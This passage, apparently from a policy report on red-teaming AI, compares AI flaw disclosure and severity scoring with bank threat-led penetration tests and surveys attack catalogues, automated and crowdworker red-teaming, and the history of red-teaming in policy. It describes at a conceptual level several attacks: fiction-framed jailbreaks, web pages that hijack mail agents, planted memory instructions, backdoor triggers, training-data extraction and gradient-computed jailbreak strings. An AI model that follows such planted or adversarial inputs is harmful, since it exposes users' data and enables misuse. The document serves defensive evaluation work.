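|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker can strike from | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker can expect repeatable success | Unclear: most attempts fail, but trying again is easy |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | Low: an ordinary subscription |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None |
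| Scope | Whether the flaw affects systems under a different security authority | Unclear: the likely victim is a person |
| Confidentiality | Whether the attacker sees protected data | None |
| Integrity | Whether the attacker can alter data | No sensible value: the model broke its rules, but no data changed |
| Availability | Whether the system stops working | None |

The first four fields describe how easy the attack is. If the scorer chooses low complexity and leaves the scope unchanged, the formula multiplies 8.22 by the four fields' weights and gives 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or about 2.84. If the flaw causes no loss of confidentiality or availability, the impact is 6.42 times the weight for integrity, which is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The total is the sum of the ease-of-attack and impact values, rounded up to one decimal place, except that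 a flaw with no impact scores zero.

The jailbreak therefore scores 0.0 if the scorer takes integrity literally, 4.3 if a broken rule counts as a low loss of integrity, and 6.5 if it counts as a high one. The definitions give no reason to prefer any of these scores. The score also doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so a jailbreak that produced a rude poem would score the same as one that produced the chemical instructions.

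A web page that hijacks the agent, reads the subscriber's mail and sends messages in their name is easier to score. The attacker needs no account, the subscriber has to ask the agent to open the page, and the losses of confidentiality and integrity are both high. Every field has a defensible value, and the resulting score is 8.1. CVSS can therefore be used for attacks on a model's users, but it is almost useless when the users themselves misuse the model.

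Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST published in 2023, lets an organisation take physical injury into account when it adjusts a score, but only if the injury results from tampering with a system or putting it out of action. Injury from a poison made with a model's instructions still wouldn't count, because providing the instructions doesn't tamper with a system or disable it.

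### From a private report to a fix

Two international standards describe what a vendor should do when someone outside the company finds a flaw. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how the vendor deals with outsiders, including how it receives reports and publishes advice to users. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work of verifying the report, developing and releasing a remedy, and watching for problems afterwards. Together they support coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix the flaw before telling the public.

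Most of this transfers easily. The developer of the example model could publish a contact address, run the reported prompt many times to verify the flaw, and tell the finder what it plans to do. However, the reason for keeping the flaw private is that a fix is on the way, and Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known flaws in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have known for over a decade that tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and have made little progress in preventing this.

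Ordinary computing also has a few flaws that can't be fully patched. Sinha and colleagues compare AI flaws with Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors that experts consider unpatchable in general. The industry responded by patching specific known attacks where it could, adding safeguards that make attacks harder, and layering its defences. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. They also want testers to treat an unpatchable AI flaw as a class, like a CWE type, and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE entry.

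Under this scheme, "a fictional setting gets past refusal training" might be a class, and the novel prompt that works on one version of the example model would be an instance. The developer could mark the instance as fixed and leave the class open, which would be more accurate than marking the whole problem as fixed. Other developers would also know what to test for. But anyone with a model's help can produce thousands of variations on a jailbreak in an afternoon, and a catalogue that gave each one an identifier would be unmanageable. The scheme needs a rule for when two prompts count as the same attack, and Sinha and colleagues don't supply one.

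Released weights are a harder case. The example developer keeps its weights on its own servers, so it can add a filter for every subscriber at once. A developer that publishes weights can release an improved model, but it can't recall copies already downloaded or make anyone switch. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer disclosure periods and coordination among more parties. The extra time helps if the companies that host the model use it to add filters, but it won't stop someone who runs a private copy and wants the harmful output. Developers therefore need to do their most thorough testing before release.

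Flaws can also affect several developers at once. Sinha and colleagues cite a method Nasr and colleagues discovered for extracting training data from a model. In its best-known form, the attacker asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and after a while the model sometimes began to reproduce text from its training data. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. It might have, but several of the researchers who found the flaw worked at Google DeepMind, so a lack of information may not have been the main problem. Sinha and colleagues also say that companies have to be willing to act on what others report, which this example supports better.

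### Protection for people who report AI flaws

Coordinated disclosure depends on outsiders being willing to look for flaws. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies' terms of service discourage outsiders from doing so. The terms prohibit misuse, so a researcher who tests whether a model will assist with it may break them and lose their account or face legal action.

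Longpre and colleagues asked companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Since a criminal could also claim to be doing research, they suggested that independent institutions such as universities vet applicants, or that companies offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

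*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with rules of engagement for researchers, and called for developers to run disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs. The form has fields for how often a flaw occurs and whom it affects, which CVSS lacks. The paper also proposed a coordination centre that would pass reports on to every developer with the same problem. *No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024) had earlier called for a central body to receive companies' red-team results and logs of how the companies responded to them.

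Sinha and colleagues oppose separate disclosure centres for AI. They argue that attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or the software around it, and that flaws often arise from the interaction between the two. This is persuasive for agents, where a hijacking report may require changes to the model, the browser and the mail program, but less so for jailbreaks, because a centre that ranks its work by CVSS could give a serious jailbreak a score of zero. Extending the existing centres would probably work if they also adopted a severity measure like the one in Longpre's form.

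Sinha and colleagues agree that researchers need protection, and recommend that the company under test grant them reasonable legal protection and allow publication after a grace period. They also recommend that the red team stay within the agreed limits and follow the disclosure policy. In 2025 they found that leading AI companies' usage policies often gave good-faith researchers no such protection.

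Researchers have had limited success in getting protection from the law. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on circumventing technical locks. It concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from the companies that control the platforms rather than the ban. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research that those companies can choose to adopt. Researchers who test the systems of a company that hasn't adopted it still have to rely on that company's own terms.

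## Threat-led tests of live banks, from 2014

Bank supervisors developed the threat-led penetration test because an ordinary penetration test may not show whether a bank's staff would notice an attack. An intelligence firm works out who is likely to attack a particular bank, and testers then imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems without warning its security staff.

In 2014 the Bank of England and other UK authorities introduced CBEST, which Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework* describes as the first such scheme led by a central bank. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, UK regulators choose which firms to test and can also ask for a test after a cyber incident. In 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) followed with TIBER-EU, a common method that authorities across the EU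 may adopt.

The EU made these tests compulsory for important financial firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) of 2022. Selected firms must run one at least every three years, though the supervisor can change the frequency, according to Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), an online copy of the law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules and follows TIBER-EU closely. It covers systemically important banks, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and the largest exchanges and insurers. An authority can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test. The ECB is that authority for the most significant banks, and it issued its own guide in November 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU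 SSM implementation guide* (2025).

### One test from start to finish

Under the EU rules, a test begins when the authority notifies the bank. The bank lists all its critical or important functions and explains why the test will include or exclude each one. It must consider how much a function's failure would affect the financial system, how easily another firm could take the function over, and what else depends on it. The bank's board approves the list and explanations, and then the authority does. In CBEST, the regulator proposes the services to test, and the bank identifies the systems behind them.

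For each system, the bank also proposes "flags", the objectives the testers will try to reach. For a payments function, one flag might be the ability to release an unauthorised payment.

A small control team manages the test inside the bank. Normally nobody else at the bank except the board knows about the test, which the team refers to by a code name where possible. The bank's defenders, called the blue team, must believe that any attack they see is real. If one of them spots the testers and raises the alarm, the control team contains the response before it leads to, for example, a shutdown of the payment system. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* tells testing firms to report a bank that tips off its security staff, leaves vulnerable systems out of the scope or presses for a favourable report.

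An outside company then gathers the threat intelligence. It looks for what a criminal could find out about the bank, such as leaked staff passwords, revealing posts by employees and information for sale on the dark web. It also profiles the groups most likely to attack, including their motives and methods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, describes a group called Scattered Spider that talks helpdesk staff into resetting passwords. In a scenario based on this group, a tester might phone the bank's helpdesk and pretend to be a locked-out employee.

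The head of the control team chooses at least three scenarios, and the authority must approve the intelligence report that contains them. Together, the scenarios must cover service interruption, data corruption and the exposure of confidential information. At most one may be based on a speculative future threat instead of evidence about current attackers.

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers try to get into the bank's systems, move through them and reach the flags. They report to the control team and the authority's test managers every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a staff account, so they can find out what a more patient intruder would have achieved. The testers must record this help in their report.

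Attacking live systems can crash them or expose customers' data. The European Commission forbids testers from intentionally interrupting a critical function, and the head of the control team can suspend the test. The Bank of England lets testers stop once they could launch a destructive attack.

When the attack is over, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers write a report, and the defenders write their own, listing which of the testers' steps they detected, with log entries as evidence. Both sides then replay the attack together to identify the moments when someone could have stopped the testers. They also hold a joint exercise, known as purple teaming, in which they can try attacks that the testers had no time for.

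The bank then submits a repair plan that gives, for each finding, the root cause, the proposed repair, the staff responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing. This is much stricter than the British military handbook, which doesn't call for any written response from a red team's sponsor. In the UK, supervisors then follow the repairs for six to 12 months or longer.

Finally, the EU authority issues an attestation that the test met the framework's requirements, for which the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) provides a template. The European Commission requires the attestation to give the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the attack and the documents that the authority examined, but not the findings. Neither CBEST nor TIBER-EU has a pass mark, so a bank can receive the same attestation whether its testers reached every flag or none.

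| Stage | EU rules | CBEST, typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Scope document within 6 months of notification | 6 weeks |
| Threat intelligence | Usually about 4 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | 14 weeks, including planning and review |
| Closure | Replay within 10 weeks of the attack's end; repair plan within 8 weeks of the authority's check of both reports | 4 weeks |

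An EU test with the shortest permitted attack would take about 60 weeks if the bank used all the time allowed for the other stages, excluding waits for approval. The Bank of England says the average CBEST project takes nine to 12 months.

### Who may carry out a test

The European Commission sets minimum experience for outside testers. The team needs a manager with at least five years in penetration testing and red teaming, plus two more testers with at least two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments, and their firm must supply five references and carry insurance against negligence. The intelligence provider needs a manager with five years' experience, a colleague with two, and three references.

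A bank may use its own employees as testers if the authority agrees and those employees have worked for the bank or its group for the past year. Every third test must use external testers. The intelligence provider must always be external. In exceptional circumstances, a bank can hire people who don't meet these criteria, provided it takes and records steps to reduce the added risk.

CBEST relies more on examinations. The Bank of England accredits the firms, which must also belong to CREST, an industry body for security testing companies. CREST examines the individuals who lead simulated attacks, and it can investigate a firm that manipulates a test.

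### What the tests find

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests, and most of the weaknesses they found were ordinary. Testers exploited weak passwords, passwords that staff had saved in spreadsheets or shared folders, accounts with more access than their users needed, and systems that lacked security updates. Some firms had not separated their critical systems from the rest of the network. Others had poorly tuned alarms, or helpdesks that barely checked who was calling.

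The Bank counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. It doesn't give the number of failed attempts or how often testers reached their flags, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The report also doesn't compare tested firms with similar untested ones, so it doesn't show whether the tests reduce real break-ins.

Testers simulating state hackers and organised criminals often succeeded through bad passwords. A cheaper penetration test could have found many of the same flaws, but only a test that the defenders don't know about can show whether they notice an intruder during an ordinary working week.

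### Testing a developer's network and weights

This regime would suit an AI developer's own network with few changes. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) states that entities of any type or size can use the method, in finance or elsewhere, and mentions telecommunications and utilities as sectors a country might include.

For the developer of the example model, the critical functions might be storing the weights, training new models and running the service for customers. The test could have three scenarios: a foreign intelligence service tries to copy the weights, a bribed employee alters the training data, and criminals try to shut the service down. The intelligence provider could investigate these attackers much as it would for a bank. The Bank of England's advice on simulating a malicious insider, which includes using real staff profiles and devices, also applies directly.

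The flag for the model weights should be a decoy file of similar size stored in the same place, because copying the real weights to a computer outside the company would create the risk that the test is about. The size matters because the weights of a large model are a lot of data to move unnoticed. Testers who reach the training data could change a harmless marked record, and the control team would have to make sure that someone restored it before the next training run.

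DORA doesn't apply to AI developers as such, but it could affect one through a customer. It requires a bank's contract with any technology supplier that supports critical functions to oblige the supplier to take part in the bank's test (Council of the European Union, 2022). If a bank used the example model to screen payments, the developer might have to cooperate. But the bank would be testing its payments and would have little reason to include the theft of the developer's weights. A test of weight theft would happen only if the developer volunteered or a new law required it.

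### What is a critical function of a model?

The Bank of England defines an important service by the harm its disruption would cause. This definition works for some failures of the example model. If thousands of companies have built the model into their products, an outage could be serious, and the EU's questions about substitutes and dependent firms are the right ones.

Misuse is different because the service keeps working. When a subscriber gets instructions for making a poison, the service has responded quickly and the data are intact, so a list of functions that must keep running won't cover this case. The developer would need to start from a list of harms that the model must not help to cause, such as a poisoning or a large fraud, and treat the safeguards against each harm as the critical function.

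The scope document would still be useful. It would list every serious harm the developer had identified and give a reason for each one left out of the test, and the developer's board would have to approve it. That would make it harder to test only the harms that the model already refuses to assist with.

### Threat intelligence on misuse

Intelligence firms can base a bank's scenarios on many earlier break-ins. For a model, the most direct evidence is the developer's records of suspended accounts, which show what people tried to do and how they phrased their requests. The intelligence provider would need access to these records, and the developer would have to protect the privacy of users who had done nothing wrong. The records also omit anyone the developer failed to catch.

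This evidence would probably support realistic scenarios for fraud, which is common. It would be much weaker for a biological attack, which is rare, so that scenario would have to rely more on expert judgement. The EU's limit of one speculative scenario per test would be a problem, since a developer might reasonably want to test several catastrophes that have never happened.

*Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) recommends threat modelling for such cases. Experts write out the steps by which a particular actor and a particular capability of the model could lead to a catastrophe, so that others can challenge each step. This is closer to the military assumptions check than to intelligence about real groups, but it gives testers something definite to attempt.

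### Adversary simulation

Ee and his colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a nonprofit research organisation, asked NIST to recommend "adversary simulation", in which skilled people pursue a malicious goal with the help of an AI system while imitating a real adversary's resources and persistence. They contrast it with more open-ended testing, such as OpenAI's work with about 50 outside experts who each spent 10 to 40 hours looking for unwanted behaviour in GPT-4. A simulation could last weeks or months, and because of the cost, they would use it mainly for threats to national security.

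The main example is a RAND study that asked 14 teams of three people to plan a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Eight specialists in security and biology then assessed the plans.

The teams without a model were a control group, needed because a team that produces a dangerous plan with a chatbot might have produced the same plan with a search engine. A bank test doesn't need a control group, because testers who reach the bank's payment system have plainly done something they couldn't do before. Ee and colleagues are right to ask for this comparison, but with 14 teams divided among three conditions (two different models and no model), only a large difference would stand out from the ordinary variation between teams.

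The RAND design has no blue team. A developer could combine the two methods by giving testers ordinary subscriptions and 12 weeks to pursue a harmful goal on the live product, without telling the staff who monitor accounts for misuse. The test would show whether those staff noticed, how long they took and whether the testers simply opened new accounts. If the filters stopped the testers completely, the control team could give them a leg-up, a version without filters, to find out whether the model's refusal training would stop them by itself. A control group would attempt the same goal without the model.

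The developer may update the model several times in 12 weeks, so the testers would have to record which version they used for each attempt. They might also obtain dangerous information, so the flag for a poison scenario should be a written plan that specialists judge workable, and nobody should make the poison.

### Testers and supervisors for models

The EU's experience requirements would exclude some of the people best suited to testing a model. A biologist who can tell whether a plan would work may never have done a penetration test. Someone who has spent five years testing banks' security may know little about jailbreaks. Few people have five years' experience with chatbots, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. A model-testing team would need a different mix of skills, and probably its own examinations.

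CREST's recent work on AI doesn't fill this gap. *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) describes an optional module, launched in July, that lets firms show clients they use AI responsibly in penetration tests. Poireault doesn't mention any requirement for competence in testing AI models, so a developer shouldn't treat the accreditation as evidence that a firm can red-team a chatbot.

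It is also unclear who would attest to a test of a model. The authority supervising a bank can order a test, reject unqualified testers and send back an inadequate plan. The European Commission requires the authority to assign a test manager and at least one alternate to each test, and to take part in every phase. An AI supervisor would need similar powers, staff who understand models and, for some weapons scenarios, access to secret information. In the EU, the Commission is the obvious candidate because it oversees model providers' duties under the AI Act. In the US, NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, has more relevant expertise, but NIST writes guidance and doesn't supervise companies.

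An attestation like the EU's would show the public which harms the testers attempted, which they left out and how long they worked. It wouldn't certify that the model was safe, though a developer might be tempted to advertise it that way. A developer could replace its model several times within the EU's three-year interval between tests, so the supervisor would have to require new tests for major releases.

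## Red teaming reaches machine learning, 2018–2024

When Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, most known attacks on machine learning came from research papers, whereas red team tests of banks draw on recorded break-ins. Research communities also had different names for the same attack. MITRE and NIST have since built catalogues that give testers a common vocabulary.

### Two catalogues of attacks

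In October 2020 MITRE, Microsoft and several other organisations published a table of attacks on machine learning, which MITRE later developed into ATLAS. ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK and links its techniques to case studies. The October 2025 version had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE. EC-Council, a security training company, has since counted 57 case studies.

The October 2025 version introduced labels for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means researchers have made the technique work in a research setting. "Demonstrated" means it worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means a real attacker has used it. A supervisor adapting the EU's bank tests to AI could use these labels to require, for example, that two scenarios out of three rely on realized techniques.

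MITRE also added techniques for attacking agents. In one, the attacker plants instructions in the agent's memory, where they can influence later conversations. After a successful hijacking, someone testing the example model should open a new conversation and check whether the planted instruction still has an effect. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, where one defence may block more than one attack. By May, MITRE (2026) was writing software to replay attacks from the catalogue, starting with prompt injection against companies' chatbots.

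NIST's catalogue is more abstract, because it classifies attacks by their properties. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at MITRE, wrote the first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST replaced it with a new draft in 2023 and published voluntary guidelines in January 2024, which it revised and finalised in 2025.

The finalised edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) first separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. It then classifies each attack by its stage in the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

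Poisoning attacks happen during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training data or tampers with the model itself. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input after the model is deployed to cause an error. A backdoor usually requires access at both stages. The attacker first trains the model to react to a hidden signal, such as an odd phrase, and later puts that signal in an input.

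Three of the goals come from ordinary computer security. An attacker may want to stop the system from working (availability), make it produce wrong results (integrity) or extract information such as its training data (privacy). For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the developer's restrictions on what the model may do. CVSS has no equivalent, so the jailbreak in the form of a novel had three possible severity scores.

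Capabilities are the things an attacker can control. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs at deployment, and "query access", the ability to send the model inputs and see the results. An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (everything about the system) to black-box (little or nothing), with gray-box in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and recommend white-box analysis mainly for testing a system against the worst possible adversary.

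The table applies these categories to the example model.

| Attack | Stage | Goal | What the attacker controls | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subscriber asks for a dangerous chemical as a scene in a novel | Deployment | Misuse | Their own prompts | Black-box |
| A web page makes the agent forward the user's mail | Deployment | Privacy | A page that the agent reads | Black-box |
| A fraudster gets the model to repeat personal details from its training data | Deployment | Privacy | Their own prompts | Black-box |
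| A company fills the web with false claims so that the next model repeats them | Training | Integrity | Part of the training data | Black-box |
| A data supplier plants a phrase that makes the agent approve false invoices | Both | Integrity | Training data, then an input | Gray-box |

The table would help a developer notice gaps in its plans. The first three attacks require only a subscription or a web page, and a team of chatbot testers would probably try them. The last two require access to the training data months before release, so testers who arrive when the model is finished can only look for their effects.

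Vassilev and colleagues also number each class of attack. Direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the malicious prompt, is NISTAML.018. The number is the same for all four attacker goals, so a tester has to report the goal as well. The classes are so broad that a thousand different jailbreaks would share one number. Coordinated disclosure needs a rule for deciding when two prompts count as the same attack, and the taxonomy therefore doesn't provide one.

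Vassilev and colleagues also limit their taxonomy to failures caused by an attacker, so it does not cover an agent that deletes a user's files on its own initiative. They leave conventional attacks on the developer's servers to other catalogues.

Known defences against attacks on machine-learning systems are weak. Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions, but nobody has comparable proofs for the machine-learning methods in common use. Some researchers have proved limits on what popular defences can achieve. A red team therefore shouldn't skip an attack because the developer has installed the recommended mitigation.

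The 2025 edition has less than a page on the security of agents. On 9 November 2026, Hamin and four co-authors released a draft of its successor, SP 2400-102, under the same title. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents, which now have their own index. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". The SI agents that NIST, NSA and CISA defined in October can contain several sub-agents, so testers may need to check whether hijacking one gives an attacker control of the others.

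NIST had already asked for information about agent security in January. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions that some organisations follow established security practice and give an agent only the access it needs, while others try newer ideas such as an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks instructions by who gave them. A red team would test the first defence by looking for access the agent shouldn't have, and the second by planting instructions falsely attributed to a higher-ranked source.

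### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much of the research behind these catalogues assumes a white-box attacker who uses gradients. A gradient describes how much the model's output would change if the attacker slightly raised or lowered each number in the input.

Suppose a simple image classifier multiplies each input number *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every input by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, for a total increase of ε × Σ|*w*ᵢ|. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the attacker changes each number by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score rises by about 15. That could easily change the label, although a person would hardly notice the change to the image.

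Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and four co-authors criticised this line of research in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023). They brought together people from industry and academia and could not identify an attacker who had used gradients in a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). Attackers had easier options, such as altering the logo on a fake login page until a detector no longer recognised it. Anderson also co-wrote NIST's 2025 taxonomy, so the people who catalogue these attacks know about the criticism.

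*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that monitors a network for intruders. An outsider normally can't see the model's gradients or send it test queries, and can't change one feature of the network traffic without affecting others. The paper considers blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, the most practical attack.

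The evidence is too weak to fully support the slogan, because successful attackers have no reason to explain their methods and victims may never find out they were attacked. But it does support first testing attacks that require little effort.

The argument is only partly right for foundation models. Most jailbreaks are ordinary text that people can write without mathematics. But in 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used gradients to compute strings of odd-looking characters that made openly released models answer harmful requests. Some of the same strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights were secret. An attacker could likewise compute a string on another company's released weights and use it against the example model, and anyone could then copy the string. A red team should therefore test strings computed on other models, even though the developer's own weights never leave its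 servers.

### Automated attackers and crowdworkers

Two projects published in 2022 shaped how developers red-team language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used one model to attack another. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights.

"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" (2022) began by using a copy of DeepMind's language model Gopher to write test questions for a chatbot also built on Gopher. The copy was given the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and continued the list until it had produced half a million different questions. The chatbot answered each one, and a classifier (a model trained to recognise offensive language) marked about 3.7% of the replies, more than 18,000, as offensive.

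Perez and colleagues then tried several ways to raise that rate. In the most aggressive one, they used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. More than 40% of the questions now drew an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". Asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well, so training led the model to repeat that question.

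The attack success rate had therefore risen more than tenfold while the questions became much less varied. A standard that set a target for the success rate alone would encourage such repetition and reward teams for choosing a lenient judge. Feffer and colleagues point out that the data used to train such classifiers cover only certain types of offensive reply. A classifier for rude language could easily fail to flag a polite and accurate recipe for a poison.

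In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues (2024) also rewarded the attacking model for trying new kinds of prompts, which made its prompts more varied. Other teams had the attacking model read each refusal and revise its prompt until the target complied. A fixed list of questions doesn't imitate an attacker who learns from failure in this way.

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the US for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The workers held conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. Afterwards the workers rated their own success on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic published all 38,961 attacks so that other developers could use them.

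The number of workers exaggerates the variety of the testing, since about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks.

Ganguli and colleagues compared four kinds of assistant, each in three sizes from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The first was an ordinary language model, and the second was instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third generated 16 replies and offered the two that a separate model scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained on human ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Only the fourth became clearly harder to attack at larger sizes. The assistant that selected among 16 replies was the hardest to attack overall, though often because it gave evasive answers.

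The most useful result for anyone writing a standard concerns the judges. Ganguli and colleagues had three other people review a sample of the conversations and decide whether each attack had succeeded. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three reviewers' ratings had a kappa of 0.49, which fell to 0.32 when Ganguli and colleagues added the attacker's own rating as a fourth. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, these figures correspond to agreement on about 75% and 66% of pairs of ratings.

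When judges disagree this much, a developer could make its model look safer by changing the judges. A standard would need to specify who judges, what instructions they receive and how much they must agree before anyone reports a success rate. The drop to 0.32 is also a good reason not to let testers judge their own results.

The finding that larger models trained on human feedback are harder to attack has not held up as a general rule. In *HarmBench* (2024), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and found no relationship between size and resistance within model families. They used newer and often automated attacks, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier finding. Developers still can't assume that a larger model needs less testing.

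### How the term entered policy

OpenAI began working with outside experts on GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before release. The company said there were more than 50, and its published report names 41 of them. They came from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and computer security. One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature and suppliers' catalogues, and found that it could suggest a purchasable alternative to a given compound.

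Expert testers can recognise a dangerous answer that a crowdworker would miss. But OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts favoured people with advanced education and ties to English-speaking Western countries. The experts also had no say over the release. Feffer and colleagues see this as a general problem, because employees have a conflict of interest in recommending that a model be held back, while outsiders who are more willing to do so usually can't enforce the recommendation.

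In August 2023 the organisers of a public event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, used a much larger and less specialised group. With White House support, they invited 2,244 people to attack chatbots from eight companies in 50-minute sessions. Participants picked from a list of challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make a false political claim. Judges accepted 2,702 of the 17,469 conversations (about 15%) as successful.

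That percentage is a poor measure of the models' safety. Many participants had never tried red teaming, they chose their own challenges, and a person who gave up after two messages counted as much as one who persisted for half an hour. The event was more useful for finding ideas for further testing and for involving people whom an AI company wouldn't normally hire.

The 2024 event defined a finding more carefully, as a case where a model's behaviour didn't match its documentation. In *To Err is AI* (2024), Sean McGregor and colleagues report that 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for such mismatches. A panel from the model's own safety programme decided which reports justified a change to the documentation, and successful participants received cash. This definition gives judges a written reference to compare the model with, much as a software tester has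 a specification. Its obvious weakness is that testers have little to disprove if the developer makes few claims in its documentation.

Governments had meanwhile become interested in red teaming as a policy tool. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies promised the White House they would have insiders and outsiders test their models before release. On 12 September, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, held a workshop to advise the UK government before its AI Safety Summit.

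*Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants thought the AI community used the term "red teaming" loosely and that the first step should be a shared taxonomy. They considered red teaming useful for known and medium-term risks but less so for unknown or chronic ones. A homework tutor built on the example model could pose a chronic risk. If students gradually learn less because the tutor does too much of their work, no single conversation contains the failure, so a tester who has only an afternoon won't find it.

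The workshop participants also advised governments against making red teaming the focus of a legal mandate. They thought any mandate should cover a developer's whole approach to managing risk. Hicks and colleagues were summarising a discussion and offered no experimental evidence for this advice, but it fits the experience of bank supervisors, who combine live tests with many other requirements.

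Seven weeks later, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentioned red teaming eight times. It defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often with the developer's cooperation and in a controlled environment. Under this definition, dedicated red teams most often do the testing, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations of the system and risks from its misuse.

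The order's definition differs greatly from NIST's older one, which describes a red team as a group that imitates an attack on an enterprise. Under the order, a team could test a model for unintentional discrimination without imitating any attacker. Because the definition is qualified with "often" and "most often", it doesn't require an adversary, a controlled environment or a separate team. Almost any organised search for faults would qualify, so a developer could hardly fail to conform.

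The definition mattered in practice because the order required companies training the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. The order also told the Commerce Department to develop guidelines for the tests. NIST, which is part of the department, wrote its generative AI guide, AI 600-1, under the same order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the definition's legal force, but companies and researchers had already adopted the broad meaning of "red teaming".

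### The "security theater" charge

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied what people were doing when they did what they called red teaming. They examined six exercises with public reports: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and the 2023 DEF CON event. They also classified 104 research papers and read the public comments that NIST received when it asked for advice on carrying out the executive order.

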